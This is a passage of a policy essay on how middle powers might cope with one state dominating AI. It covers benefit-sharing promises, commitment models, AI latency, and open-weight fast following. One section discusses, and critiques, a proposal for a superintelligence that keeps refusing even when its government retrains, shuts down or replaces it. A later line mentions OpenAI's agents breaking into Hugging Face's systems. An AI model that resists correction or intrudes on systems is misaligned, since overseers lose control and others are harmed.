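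Which countries accepted these terms would depend on which state was dominant. American allies already tolerate the NPT's inequality and would probably tolerate a similar one under the United States, but they would be far more suspicious of the same terms from China. If China became dominant and asked developing countries to renounce frontier models, they could cite its own Global AI Governance Initiative against it, as the have-nots have cited Article VI against the nuclear powers.

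## Whether a dominant state's promise to share can be believed

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted a promise of civilian nuclear technology that didn't specify how much they would get or who would supply it. A state that dominated AI could promise far more because it would have far more to give, but no court or rival could force it to keep its promise. Other countries would have to judge the promise by what the dominant state would lose by breaking it.

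### What a leader could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways to share AI's benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money, and adds a say in governance as a further form. A recipient also needs to know what it would keep if the dominant state stopped sharing.

| What is shared | Example | What the recipient keeps if sharing stops |
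| --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Subsidised use over the internet | Only the work already done |
| Computing power | Chips in the recipient's own data centre | The chips, which fall behind within a few years |
| Money | Grants from a global fund | Whatever it has saved or built |
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies | The shares, unless the leader freezes or taxes them |
| Technology | Model weights and training methods | The copies and the knowledge |
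| A vote | A seat on a body that governs frontier models | A formal right that the leader can ignore |

Money is the most flexible of these, since a government can spend it on anything, including AI. It would be worth less under dominance, when a single seller could raise the price of AI or refuse to sell. Cheap access matters most to the poorest users. Dennis and colleagues calculate that, at early 2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

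Some benefits would spread without any promise. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish between benefits that markets spread passively and benefits that someone transfers deliberately. Companies want foreign customers and prices have been falling, so deliberate sharing could prove unnecessary. But a dominant state could also create a need for deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues warn that such a state might restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions.

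### Proposals for sharing

The best-known proposal would bind companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI developers commit, before they have any prospect of enormous profits, to donating part of them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product. It would owe 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world product, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above that.

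In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Split equally among the ten billion or so people likely to be alive then, that would be about $50 each, too little to replace anyone's wages.

Promising early to share windfall profits from AI would cost a company little in expectation, because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in today's terms at about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. But the cost of keeping the promise rises as the windfall becomes more likely. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received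 about a quarter of the shares instead. A government could also forbid or tax the transfers, even if its companies had promised to make them.

Other proposals would give third countries a stake from the start. Under the "AI Growth Bond" described by Dennis and colleagues, a public body or a group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The bond's value would rise with the disruption AI caused. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project, created by treaty, that would develop advanced AI and divide the benefits fairly among its members. The Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would be more like a distributor. It could build or acquire AI systems and supply them to people the market neglects.

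*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that joint laboratories and benefit sharing could attract states to a safety treaty. But the leading state would have to join while it still needed partners, and whichever government controls the site of a jointly owned laboratory could seize it.

### Why a promise weakens as the leader grows stronger

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which states cannot trust each other to uphold a deal because there is no world government to enforce it.

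*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. To avoid war, a country that is about to become stronger has to promise its opponent a share of future gains, but once it is stronger, it would do better to keep everything. The opponent foresees this and fights while it still has the strength. Few third countries could fight a leading AI state, but those with leverage would face a similar choice. South Korea could go on supplying memory chips in return for a promise of future access, or insist on something in return immediately, while its chips were still indispensable.

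A simple model with invented numbers shows how much a leader could credibly promise. G is what the leader gains each year from other countries' cooperation, including their supplies, markets and bases. The leader pays them a share, s, every year. The discount factor, d, measures how much the leader values next year's gains compared with this year's, so at d = 0.9 a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today. If the leader ever fails to pay, the others stop cooperating for good.

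A leader that keeps its promise gains G − s every year, which is worth (G − s)/(1 − d) in total. If it breaks the promise, it gains G once and nothing afterwards. The leader therefore has reason to keep its promise only if (G − s)/(1 − d) ≥ G, which simplifies to s ≤ dG. With d = 0.9 and G = 10, the largest credible share is 9. If AI then lets the leader replace most of what others supply, and G falls to 2, the largest credible share drops to 1.8, even if the leader is no greedier than before.

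If everyone can foresee a fall in G, the leader's promise fails before the fall happens. Suppose the leader has promised 5 a year, and G will drop from 10 to 2 next year. The promise looks credible now because 5 is well below the current limit of 9. But next year the leader would be paying 5 for cooperation worth only 2, so it would stop. Since cooperation will end anyway, the leader has no reason to pay this year either, and the promise fails while the leader still depends on its partners.

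The leader could credibly promise smaller or earlier payments. It could promise 1.8 a year throughout. It could also pay 9 now and 1 a year from next year, because cooperation would then bring it a net gain of 1 a year, worth exactly the 9 it had paid. Both schemes are worth 18 in total, but the second delivers half of that before the balance of power shifts. If cooperation were going to become worthless on a known date, no promise of later payment would be credible. The leader would have no reason to pay in the final year, so its partners would stop cooperating that year. That would remove the leader's reason to pay in the year before, and so on back to the present.

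The model's assumption that everyone withdraws after a single breach is too optimistic. A leader that cheated only Senegal would probably lose only Senegal's cooperation. Governments that expect to leave office soon may also care less about the future, and with d = 0.5 the credible shares fall to 5 and 1. But the model also leaves out any wish to help other people, which may be the leader's best reason to keep its word.

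### Ways to bind the leader

Providing benefits in advance follows most directly from the model. Its main limit is that a leader can hand over only what it already has. In 2027 it could deliver chips and model weights, but not medicines that its AI would discover in 2035. Shares in AI companies avoid this limit by transferring a claim on future profits, though the Gulf states' holdings remain subject to American law. The leader also risks that a country that has received everything at once may stop cooperating.

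A leader could instead place something valuable under another party's control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about preventing war, but the same methods could back a promise to share. One is escrow, in which a third party holds an asset that the owner loses if it breaks a commitment. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

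Both sides would have to agree on how much to leave in the host country. An amount that Congress would accept today might look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The dominant state might also take the chips back by force. The host could try to destroy them first, so the dominant state would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

Reputation gives weaker protection. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a state's conduct today may reveal little about how it would act once dominant. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States now may be too small once it has far more to gain from breaking its word. The second, the "type shift" problem, is that governments change, and that power may change the people who hold it.

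Expensive gestures don't make a promise to share believable, because an aggressive government would make them too. If exploiting its advantage were worth 100 to such a government and the penalty for breaking its promise were 30, it would promise restraint, spend whatever seemed necessary to look sincere, and break its word later. In Patell and Guest's basic formal model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only when the penalty is at least as large as the gain.

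Treaties and domestic laws somewhat raise the penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over any first strike, including covert ones. Congress could similarly back a promise to share with permanent funding and a right for foreign buyers to sue in American courts. That would have protected buyers better than an ordinary contract did in June 2026. But Congress can repeal its own laws, as India learned at Tarapur, and voters may not punish a president who benefits them by breaking a promise to foreigners. China changes leaders less often, so its intentions might be steadier, but no independent court or legislature there could hold the leadership to its word.

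Other states can verify a promise to share more easily than a promise of restraint. A finance ministry knows whether promised money has arrived, although a gradual decline in the quality of a shared model is harder to detect. To verify restraint, outsiders would have to confirm that the leader's known systems could not or would not help attack them, and that it had no secret systems. Even perfect verification would only reveal a breach, and someone would still have to be able to punish it.

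Forethought suggests that countries supplying the United States with chips could demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access to frontier AI. Patell and Guest describe an automatic version, in which a detected first strike would disable some of the attacker's own key assets. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but there strong states were punishing a weaker one. A leading state would be reluctant to give others such power over it, and false alarms could be disastrous. The state could also build new data centres without the switches.

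Reassurance might still work. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be hardest to achieve if adversaries were sure that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and would want to use it against them. In reality they would doubt both, so several imperfect measures together might be enough to keep them from going to war. An adversary that expected to catch up would need protection only until then. Third countries could reason the same way, but they would need stronger assurance, because a promise that is good enough to prevent a war may still be too weak to justify closing a national AI programme.

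### AI that refuses to subjugate other states

In the first stage of Forethought's plan, middle powers would bargain for access to frontier AI. The second stage is a backup in case the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would ask it to pause or slow down and, if it declined, demand that its superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

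The United States could still outgrow every other country. It would give up only the option of conquest, which Forethought thinks is not an important US goal. In return, other countries would keep trading with it and would have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Their citizens could be very rich in absolute terms even if their governments had little influence. A more ambitious version would also train the AI to guarantee these countries equal access to frontier models, since a leader that never invaded anyone could still refuse to sell them access.

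The main objection, which Forethought raises itself, is that to bind the United States completely, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the government retrained it, switched it off, built a more powerful successor, changed the law or bombed the data centres it ran on. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might reasonably consider insane. Outsiders would also struggle to check the arrangement. Inspecting how developers trained the model would not be enough, because they would have to answer a question closer to "who would win this civil war".

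The scheme also faces technical obstacles. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, and its ordinary scientific work could still lead to new weapons. Worse, developers may need to change an AI's goals to correct a dangerous fault, and this scheme would deliberately prevent this. A state that could still repair its AI could also remove the protection for other countries, so a fully credible promise seems incompatible with human control of the AI.

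A partial version would be safer and still have some value. Developers already publish model specifications, which set out how they want their systems to behave. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other states' sovereignty to these, with public procedures for any change. Forethought wants middle powers to start demanding this kind of transparency now for AI used in the US government, because their leverage will shrink. A president could still remove the sovereignty rule, but perhaps not quickly or secretly.

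### What happened to shared vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines were a recent test of whether promises to share hold when supply is scarce. The World Health Organization and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly for rich and poor countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, with enough for about a fifth of each participating country's population, but fewer than half arrived by then. When COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a first dose, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries.

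Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers in mid-2020, before COVAX had much money, and manufacturers supplied those governments first. COVAX then relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021 India halted most vaccine exports as infections surged at home, and supplies to COVAX did not resume until November. The Novavax vaccine, which COVAX had also expected, was approved months late. Wealthy countries donated surplus doses, but many arrived close to their expiry dates.

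COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, close to its original target but two years late. For AI, a two-year delay could leave recipients with models several generations old. India's export halt is the most worrying precedent, because India had no quarrel with the countries it stopped supplying. An AI leader that ran short of chips could cut off other countries in the same way. Governments waiting for COVAX in 2021 could buy from China, which exported more than a billion doses that year. They would have no such alternative if one state dominated AI.

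### Why a dominant state might share anyway

A state made far richer by AI could give away large sums at little cost to its citizens. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the country would produce about $300 trillion a year. Giving away 0.7 per cent of that, the United Nations' target for foreign aid, would provide $2.1 trillion, roughly ten times what all official donors gave in 2024. That money could transform the poorest countries.

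Past growth has not led donor countries to give a larger share of their combined income. They gave about 0.5 per cent in aid in the early 1960s and 0.33 per cent in 2024, when they were several times richer. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the 0.7 per cent target in 2023, and they expect this record to make recipients sceptical of promises about AI. But economies have never grown tenfold within a few years, so the choices of earlier voters may be a poor guide to what voters would support after such growth.

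Values and domestic politics have sometimes sustained sharing when no rival required it. In 2003, when the United States had no equal, President George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, a programme to treat and prevent HIV abroad. It has since spent more than $100 billion, and the US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Religious groups, doctors and members of both parties defended it for two decades. In January 2025 a new administration froze foreign aid, which interrupted treatment in several countries, though it soon exempted some of the programme. PEPFAR supports the optimists' view that a dominant state would share, but also Patell and Guest's view that a change of government could suddenly stop the sharing.

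A dominant state would probably be more generous with medicines, tutoring software and cash, which would cost it little and win it gratitude, than with chips and model weights good enough to let a country refuse its demands. Sharing those would reduce its power, however rich it became. Third countries could reasonably hope for aid after dominance, but they should not count on getting such chips or weights.

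## Keeping the ability to build: nuclear latency and AI latency

Japan has no nuclear weapons, but other governments know that it could build one. It keeps about 8.6 tonnes of plutonium in the country, already extracted from used reactor fuel and enough for roughly 1,000 bombs. American military intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could make a crude weapon within a year. Some analysts think it would take under six months and others closer to two years, as Fuhrmann (2024) notes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. A country that cannot afford a frontier AI model could similarly aim to be able to replace foreign AI quickly if it had to.

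### Latency and hedging

A state has nuclear latency if it can enrich uranium or extract plutonium but has not used this ability to acquire nuclear weapons. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have had it at some time. Ten of them acquired weapons, 17 others had a weapons programme at some point, and five never had one. Some of these states came much closer to a bomb than others. In his review of Fuhrmann's book, Lodgaard distinguishes partial latency, the ability to make laboratory quantities of bomb material, from full latency, the ability to make enough for at least one bomb.

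Latency is a capability, and a state can have it without intending to hedge. Ariel Levite, who introduced the idea of nuclear hedging, defined it as a national strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, a viable option to acquire nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years. The Netherlands enriches uranium commercially, so it is latent, but few people suspect it of hedging.

The political scientist Vipin Narang divides nuclear hedgers into three types. A technical hedger develops civil technology that would shorten the path to a bomb, without any explicit plan to build one. An insurance hedger, of which Japan is the usual example, deliberately reduces the time it would need to build a bomb, in case a threat grows or an ally leaves. A hard hedger prepares most of a weapons programme but puts off the final decision, often because its leaders disagree.

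Sweden was a hard hedger. It studied weapon designs and planned reactors that could supply plutonium, while the governing Social Democrats argued over whether to build a bomb. The government kept what it called "freedom of action" for about a decade, then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Iran also resembled a hard hedger after 2003, when, according to American intelligence, it stopped organised weapons work but kept developing enrichment. South Korea has less latency than it has wanted, because its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts both enrichment and reprocessing. In November 2025 Washington said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civil use.

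### What nuclear latency has bought

Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons can deter others. It can threaten to build a bomb if a rival attacks or provokes it, threaten to build one and use it later in the same war, or leave rivals unsure whether it already has one. All three depend on the state being close to having a bomb. For his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he and his team identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He then compared how pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them became latent.

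If the newly latent state showed restraint, the two rivals' positions were 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years. If it was racing for a bomb, their positions were 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, and those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. States that raced faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

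In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) finds that threatening to build a bomb works best when a state is around the point where it can make bomb material. The state must convince Washington both that it could build a bomb and that it will stop if Washington makes concessions. A state with too little technology can't make a credible threat, while one with too much has trouble convincing Washington that it will stop. Japan used its civil nuclear programme to press for the return of Okinawa, which it got in 1972. South Korea had much less to bargain with when it tried to keep American troops from leaving in the 1970s, because it had no plutonium plant.

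Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached the gloomier conclusion that latency invites coercion and does not deter. In their statistical tests, states with nuclear latency were more likely to face American sanctions and no less likely to become targets in violent disputes. Secrecy may account for some of the hostility. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, found that the United States was friendlier to states with small, openly declared facilities and less friendly to states that hid theirs.

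These results conflict less than they seem to, because Mehta and Whitlark averaged over all latent states, while Fuhrmann separated states that showed restraint from those racing towards a weapon. Fuhrmann admits that his data record what the latent state was doing, whereas deterrence depends on what rivals believe about its programme. Whitlark and Mehta also found that danger drives states to seek latency, so some of the conflict that follows would have happened anyway.

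Iran is the clearest recent case of nuclear latency failing to deter an attack. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani once predicted that mastering the nuclear fuel cycle would make attacking the country foolhardy. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors use, but it had not built a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan much better placed, because hardly anyone believes they are racing to build a bomb. The United States also protects all three, so it is hard to tell how much their latency adds.

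Latency is also useless against an enemy that wins before the weapon is built. Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a nuclear weapon by April 1991, but the American-led coalition defeated it in February.

### What AI latency consists of

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, applied the idea of latency to AI a month before Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But they also argue that relying only on foreign AI would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on, so they want it to be able to produce a "good enough" substitute quickly in a crisis.

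Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan starts with a permanent laboratory that adapts leading open models and trains smaller ones on their outputs. Participating governments would share data and computing power, train specialists in every stage of building a model, and practise switching between suppliers. They would also agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis, with a commitment modelled on NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect that without an agreed trigger, governments would be paralysed when speed matters most. The plan sets no target for how quickly Europe should recover, although nuclear latency is measured by the time a state would need to build a weapon.

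A government could estimate that time by counting what it already has.

| Part | What to count | Why the count may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Chips on the country's soil, by type, age and owner | A foreign owner may reserve them for its own customers |
| Power | Megawatts already connected to data centres | Planned connections can take years |
| Staff | Engineers who have run or trained large models | Many may work for foreign companies |
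| Data | Text, records and test sets that the state may lawfully use | Some may sit on foreign clouds |
| Runnable models | Weights that staff have tested on local chips | A copy that nobody has run may fail with existing software |
| Training experience | Date and size of the last full training run | Skills fade as people leave and methods change |

Who owns computing power matters as much as how much of it there is. According to Chatham House, Britain's AI plan distinguishes between computing power that the state owns or allocates, private capacity in Britain, and capacity abroad through partners. In a cut-off, the government could rely on what it owns or allocates, would need legal powers to take over the private capacity, and might lose the capacity abroad. The components of computing capacity also cannot replace one another. Spare chips are useless without electricity, for example, so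 the recovery time depends on the scarcest component.

Running a model takes far fewer resources than training one. A ministry with stored weights, enough chips and practised staff could have a substitute working within days or weeks. Training a new model also takes a large cluster, people who have done it before and months of computing. Even if the first attempt succeeded, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s working at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need between nine and ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. The ability to run models is cheaper to keep, but a country with only that ability depends on others to publish good weights and could not produce new models if they stopped.

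### How much a faster recovery is worth

Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and ministries rely on a foreign model, and losing access to it would cost the country $2 billion a month. Without preparation, the country would need 18 months to get a substitute running. With stored weights, reserved chips and trained staff, it would need two months. In both cases, work on the substitute starts as soon as the government has warning of the cutoff. The substitute is weaker than the foreign model, so a quarter of the losses would continue until access returns. All these figures are invented.

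| Length of cut-off | Warning | Loss if unprepared | Loss if prepared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | None | $39 billion | $15 billion |
| 24 months | 6 months | $30 billion | $12 billion |
| 24 months | 18 months | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 19 days | None | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

If a two-year cut-off comes without warning, the unprepared country loses $2 billion a month for 18 months and $0.5 billion a month for six, or $39 billion in all. Preparation cuts that loss by $24 billion, to $15 billion. If such a cut-off had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the preparation would be worth up to $480 million a year. Preparation would also lead the government to refuse a demand that would cost it $30 billion, which it would otherwise accept to avoid the larger loss from a cut-off.

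Preparation is worthless if the warning is long or the cut-off is very short. With a long warning, even an unprepared country has time to catch up. When Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, a substitute that took two months to start would have arrived too late, and only a second model already running alongside it would have helped. The figures also apply only if one state dominates AI. In 2026, an unprepared customer could have switched to another developer and lost much less.

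### Brookings's case for preserving choice

Brookings recommends that middle powers keep enough capacity and bargaining power to stop dependence from turning into subordination. It calls this "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps control at the layers of the AI stack that matter most and accepts dependence at the others. It suggests measures such as stocks of advanced chips, software that can move between cloud providers, smaller specialised models, and open models as a fallback. It admits that none of these would close the gap in frontier computing.

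Ward-Jackson and McBride mainly want a capacity that Europe can expand in an emergency, whereas Brookings wants one that is useful every day. Brookings would start with AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Public purchasing could support this, since EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and 1 per cent would be €20 billion. A system in daily use also shows more reliably than a crisis plan how long recovery would take, because its staff already know what breaks. But this advice assumes two leading suppliers. If one state dominated AI, the systems a country could run by itself would matter more than how widely it had spread its purchases.

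### Where AI latency differs from nuclear latency

Unlike Britain's first bomb, an AI model loses much of its value once rivals have better ones. Chips lose value for the same reason, so a country would have to keep replacing them. One that kept 10,000 chips in reserve and replaced them every four years would buy 2,500 a year. If the United States dominated AI, each purchase could require American permission. A dominant China would have less control over countries that could still buy American chips, though those chips might be well behind China's.

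Nuclear latency also gives a state leverage because other governments fear the spread of nuclear weapons. A second-rate Japanese language model would not alarm Washington the way a Japanese bomb would, so AI latency is mostly insurance. It would give a country leverage if the leading state wanted to keep foreign customers or a monopoly on some dangerous capability. To protect such a monopoly, the leading state might sabotage or attack a large training run, much as Israel did with Iranian enrichment. Storing and testing existing models is much less provocative.

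A state can show that it has crossed the nuclear threshold by displaying bomb material. In the early 2000s, North Korean officials handed a visiting American nuclear scientist a jar of plutonium and told his group that they had now seen the country's deterrent. No single object would prove that a country could replace its foreign AI, but the country could switch off foreign models in a ministry for a week and publish how well the substitute worked. A nuclear state could not safely run a comparable test.

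Many essential services don't need the newest model, which is the best reply to the problem of ageing. A model that can summarise patient records or translate tax forms in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030. This holds for work with a fixed standard, but not for contests. A bank or an army defending itself with a four-year-old model could face attackers using a current one. If one state dominated AI, latency could therefore keep another country's hospitals open without making that country safe from the dominant state.

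### The European, South Korean and Japanese programmes

The European Union is gaining computing power faster than experience in training models. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. Brookings reports that they could receive up to €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU, and that the target for private investment is at least €20 billion. The first should open around mid-2028, so they won't add to Europe's latency before then. Europe already has JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 chips of the H100 generation. It could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months if its scientific users gave up all their time. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips, the size the Commission described in 2025, could do it in about one month. Europe is further from having enough people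 who have trained models on that scale, or an agreement on who would decide to start a training run.

South Korea is stronger than Europe in three ways: several of its teams have recent experience training models, it makes its own memory chips, and it has one government to decide when a crisis has begun. Its science ministry says that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, after eight in 2025, when the United States had 59 and China 35. The Korean models still trail the best American and Chinese ones. According to Chatham House, South Korea's lead strategist sought "full-stack" independence when the country announced $75 billion of AI investment in June 2025. The country is far from that goal, and most of the public money in its new frontier project would go on Nvidia chips.

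Japan is preparing for a narrower kind of cut-off. Noetra, a state-backed venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to build models for robots and industry. Around the 2028 fiscal year, it expects to have a model that handles several kinds of data, followed by one for robots around 2030. These could keep factories running, but they would not necessarily replace a general-purpose model in a ministry or a bank.

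On these figures, South Korea is closest to being able to train its own substitute, while Europe could probably run an existing open model on public machines. Both would need American chips to keep these abilities into the 2030s. If the United States became dominant and stopped selling them chips, the ones they already had would stay useful for a few years. If China became dominant, they could probably keep buying American chips, and the more urgent problem would be the loss of new Chinese open models.

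## Following fast with open weights and distillation

A country that can run stored models but not train new ones depends on others continuing to publish new models. Fast following is a strategy that relies on this dependence. The follower lets a leader pay for the experiments that show what works, including those that fail, and reproduces most of the result some months later for much less money. If many countries could do this, no state would dominate AI for long, so a state close to dominance would have good reason to stop them.

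### How a follower catches up

Copying is cheaper than discovery partly because the follower already knows that the goal is reachable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek worked out a method of its own and published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, just over four months later. Open models had needed more than a year to match OpenAI's earlier GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

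Followers also need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in January 2026, used about one-eleventh as much computation in training as OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's capability index. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes computation used for failed experiments.

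Open weights and distillation help followers at different stages of building a model. A developer first pretrains a model on huge amounts of data, which gives it its basic abilities, and then post-trains it for particular kinds of task. A follower that downloads open weights skips pretraining, which needs the most computing power. Distillation mainly helps with post-training. A strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the follower trains a "student" model on the results. The student acquires selected skills but never the teacher's full range, and its developer still needs advanced chips.

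A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation has spread from research into industry, and that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheap enough for manufacturers (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

Most countries would follow by adapting open models from Chinese or American developers. AI Singapore, for example, trained the first version of its Southeast Asian language model from scratch, then built on open models from Meta and Google, and added a version built on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. It could change suppliers because several companies were publishing good weights at the same time. Its model trails the frontier by as much as the model it builds on, plus the months that the local work takes.

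### How far behind the followers are

Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counts an open model as caught up when chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference in scores. If the open model has to outscore the closed one, the lag is six months.

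The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI warns that followers may not be able to repeat the jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber in October.

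Such figures can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers may train their models on the kinds of question that public tests contain. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the leading models in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, while Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

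*How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML coding test, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The paper also found that the lag has grown since R1, while AISI found that it has shrunk. Both could be right, since AISI tested only cyber skills.

Tests can underrate open models, because the outside companies that host them for testers sometimes run them badly. Tests can also understate the leaders' advantage, because leading developers don't always release their best models. For tasks that no model has been specifically trained to do, it is safer to plan on a lag of six to eight months than four.

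### Why a constant lag can hide a widening gap

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose the leader's capability, measured by the length of the tasks its models can complete, doubles every D months, and a follower is L months behind. The leader's capability has doubled L/D times since it was at the follower's current level, so it is now 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

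| Follower's lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.4 times behind | 2 times | 4 times |
| 8 months | 2 times behind | 4 times | 16 times |

If D falls from four months to two, a government with a constant four-month lag goes from two times behind to four times behind. It could miss this change if it tracked only the lag, and it would have to halve the lag to stay two times behind. In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put D for cyber tasks at roughly eight months, but that was before the jump of April 2026. The factor measures capability, not economic value, since a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

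An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score well below the best of them. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The lag also grows between releases. If a developer releases a model that is four months behind the frontier and takes six months to release the next one, it is ten months behind just before the second release. Moonshot expects its usual six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a one-year interval, a four-month lag at release would grow to 16 months before the next release. If capability doubled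 every four months, the developer's greatest disadvantage would rise from about sixfold to sixteenfold. A country that could switch to another developer's model would lose less.

### The argument for following fast

The case for the strategy has four premises:

1. Developers will keep publishing the weights of strong models.
2. Followers will still be able to train on the outputs of stronger models.
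3. They will be able to buy the chips they need.
4. A model near the frontier will be good enough for their purposes.

### Whether strong models will stay public

Some developers have already become more selective about which model weights they publish. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as closed, although the company publishes the weights of other Qwen models. Meta, whose Llama models were once among the strongest open ones, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights.

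Safety also gives governments a reason to restrict publication, since nobody can recall published weights. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Open models also help defenders. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Governments may still ban publication if open models become as good at cyberattacks as Mythos.

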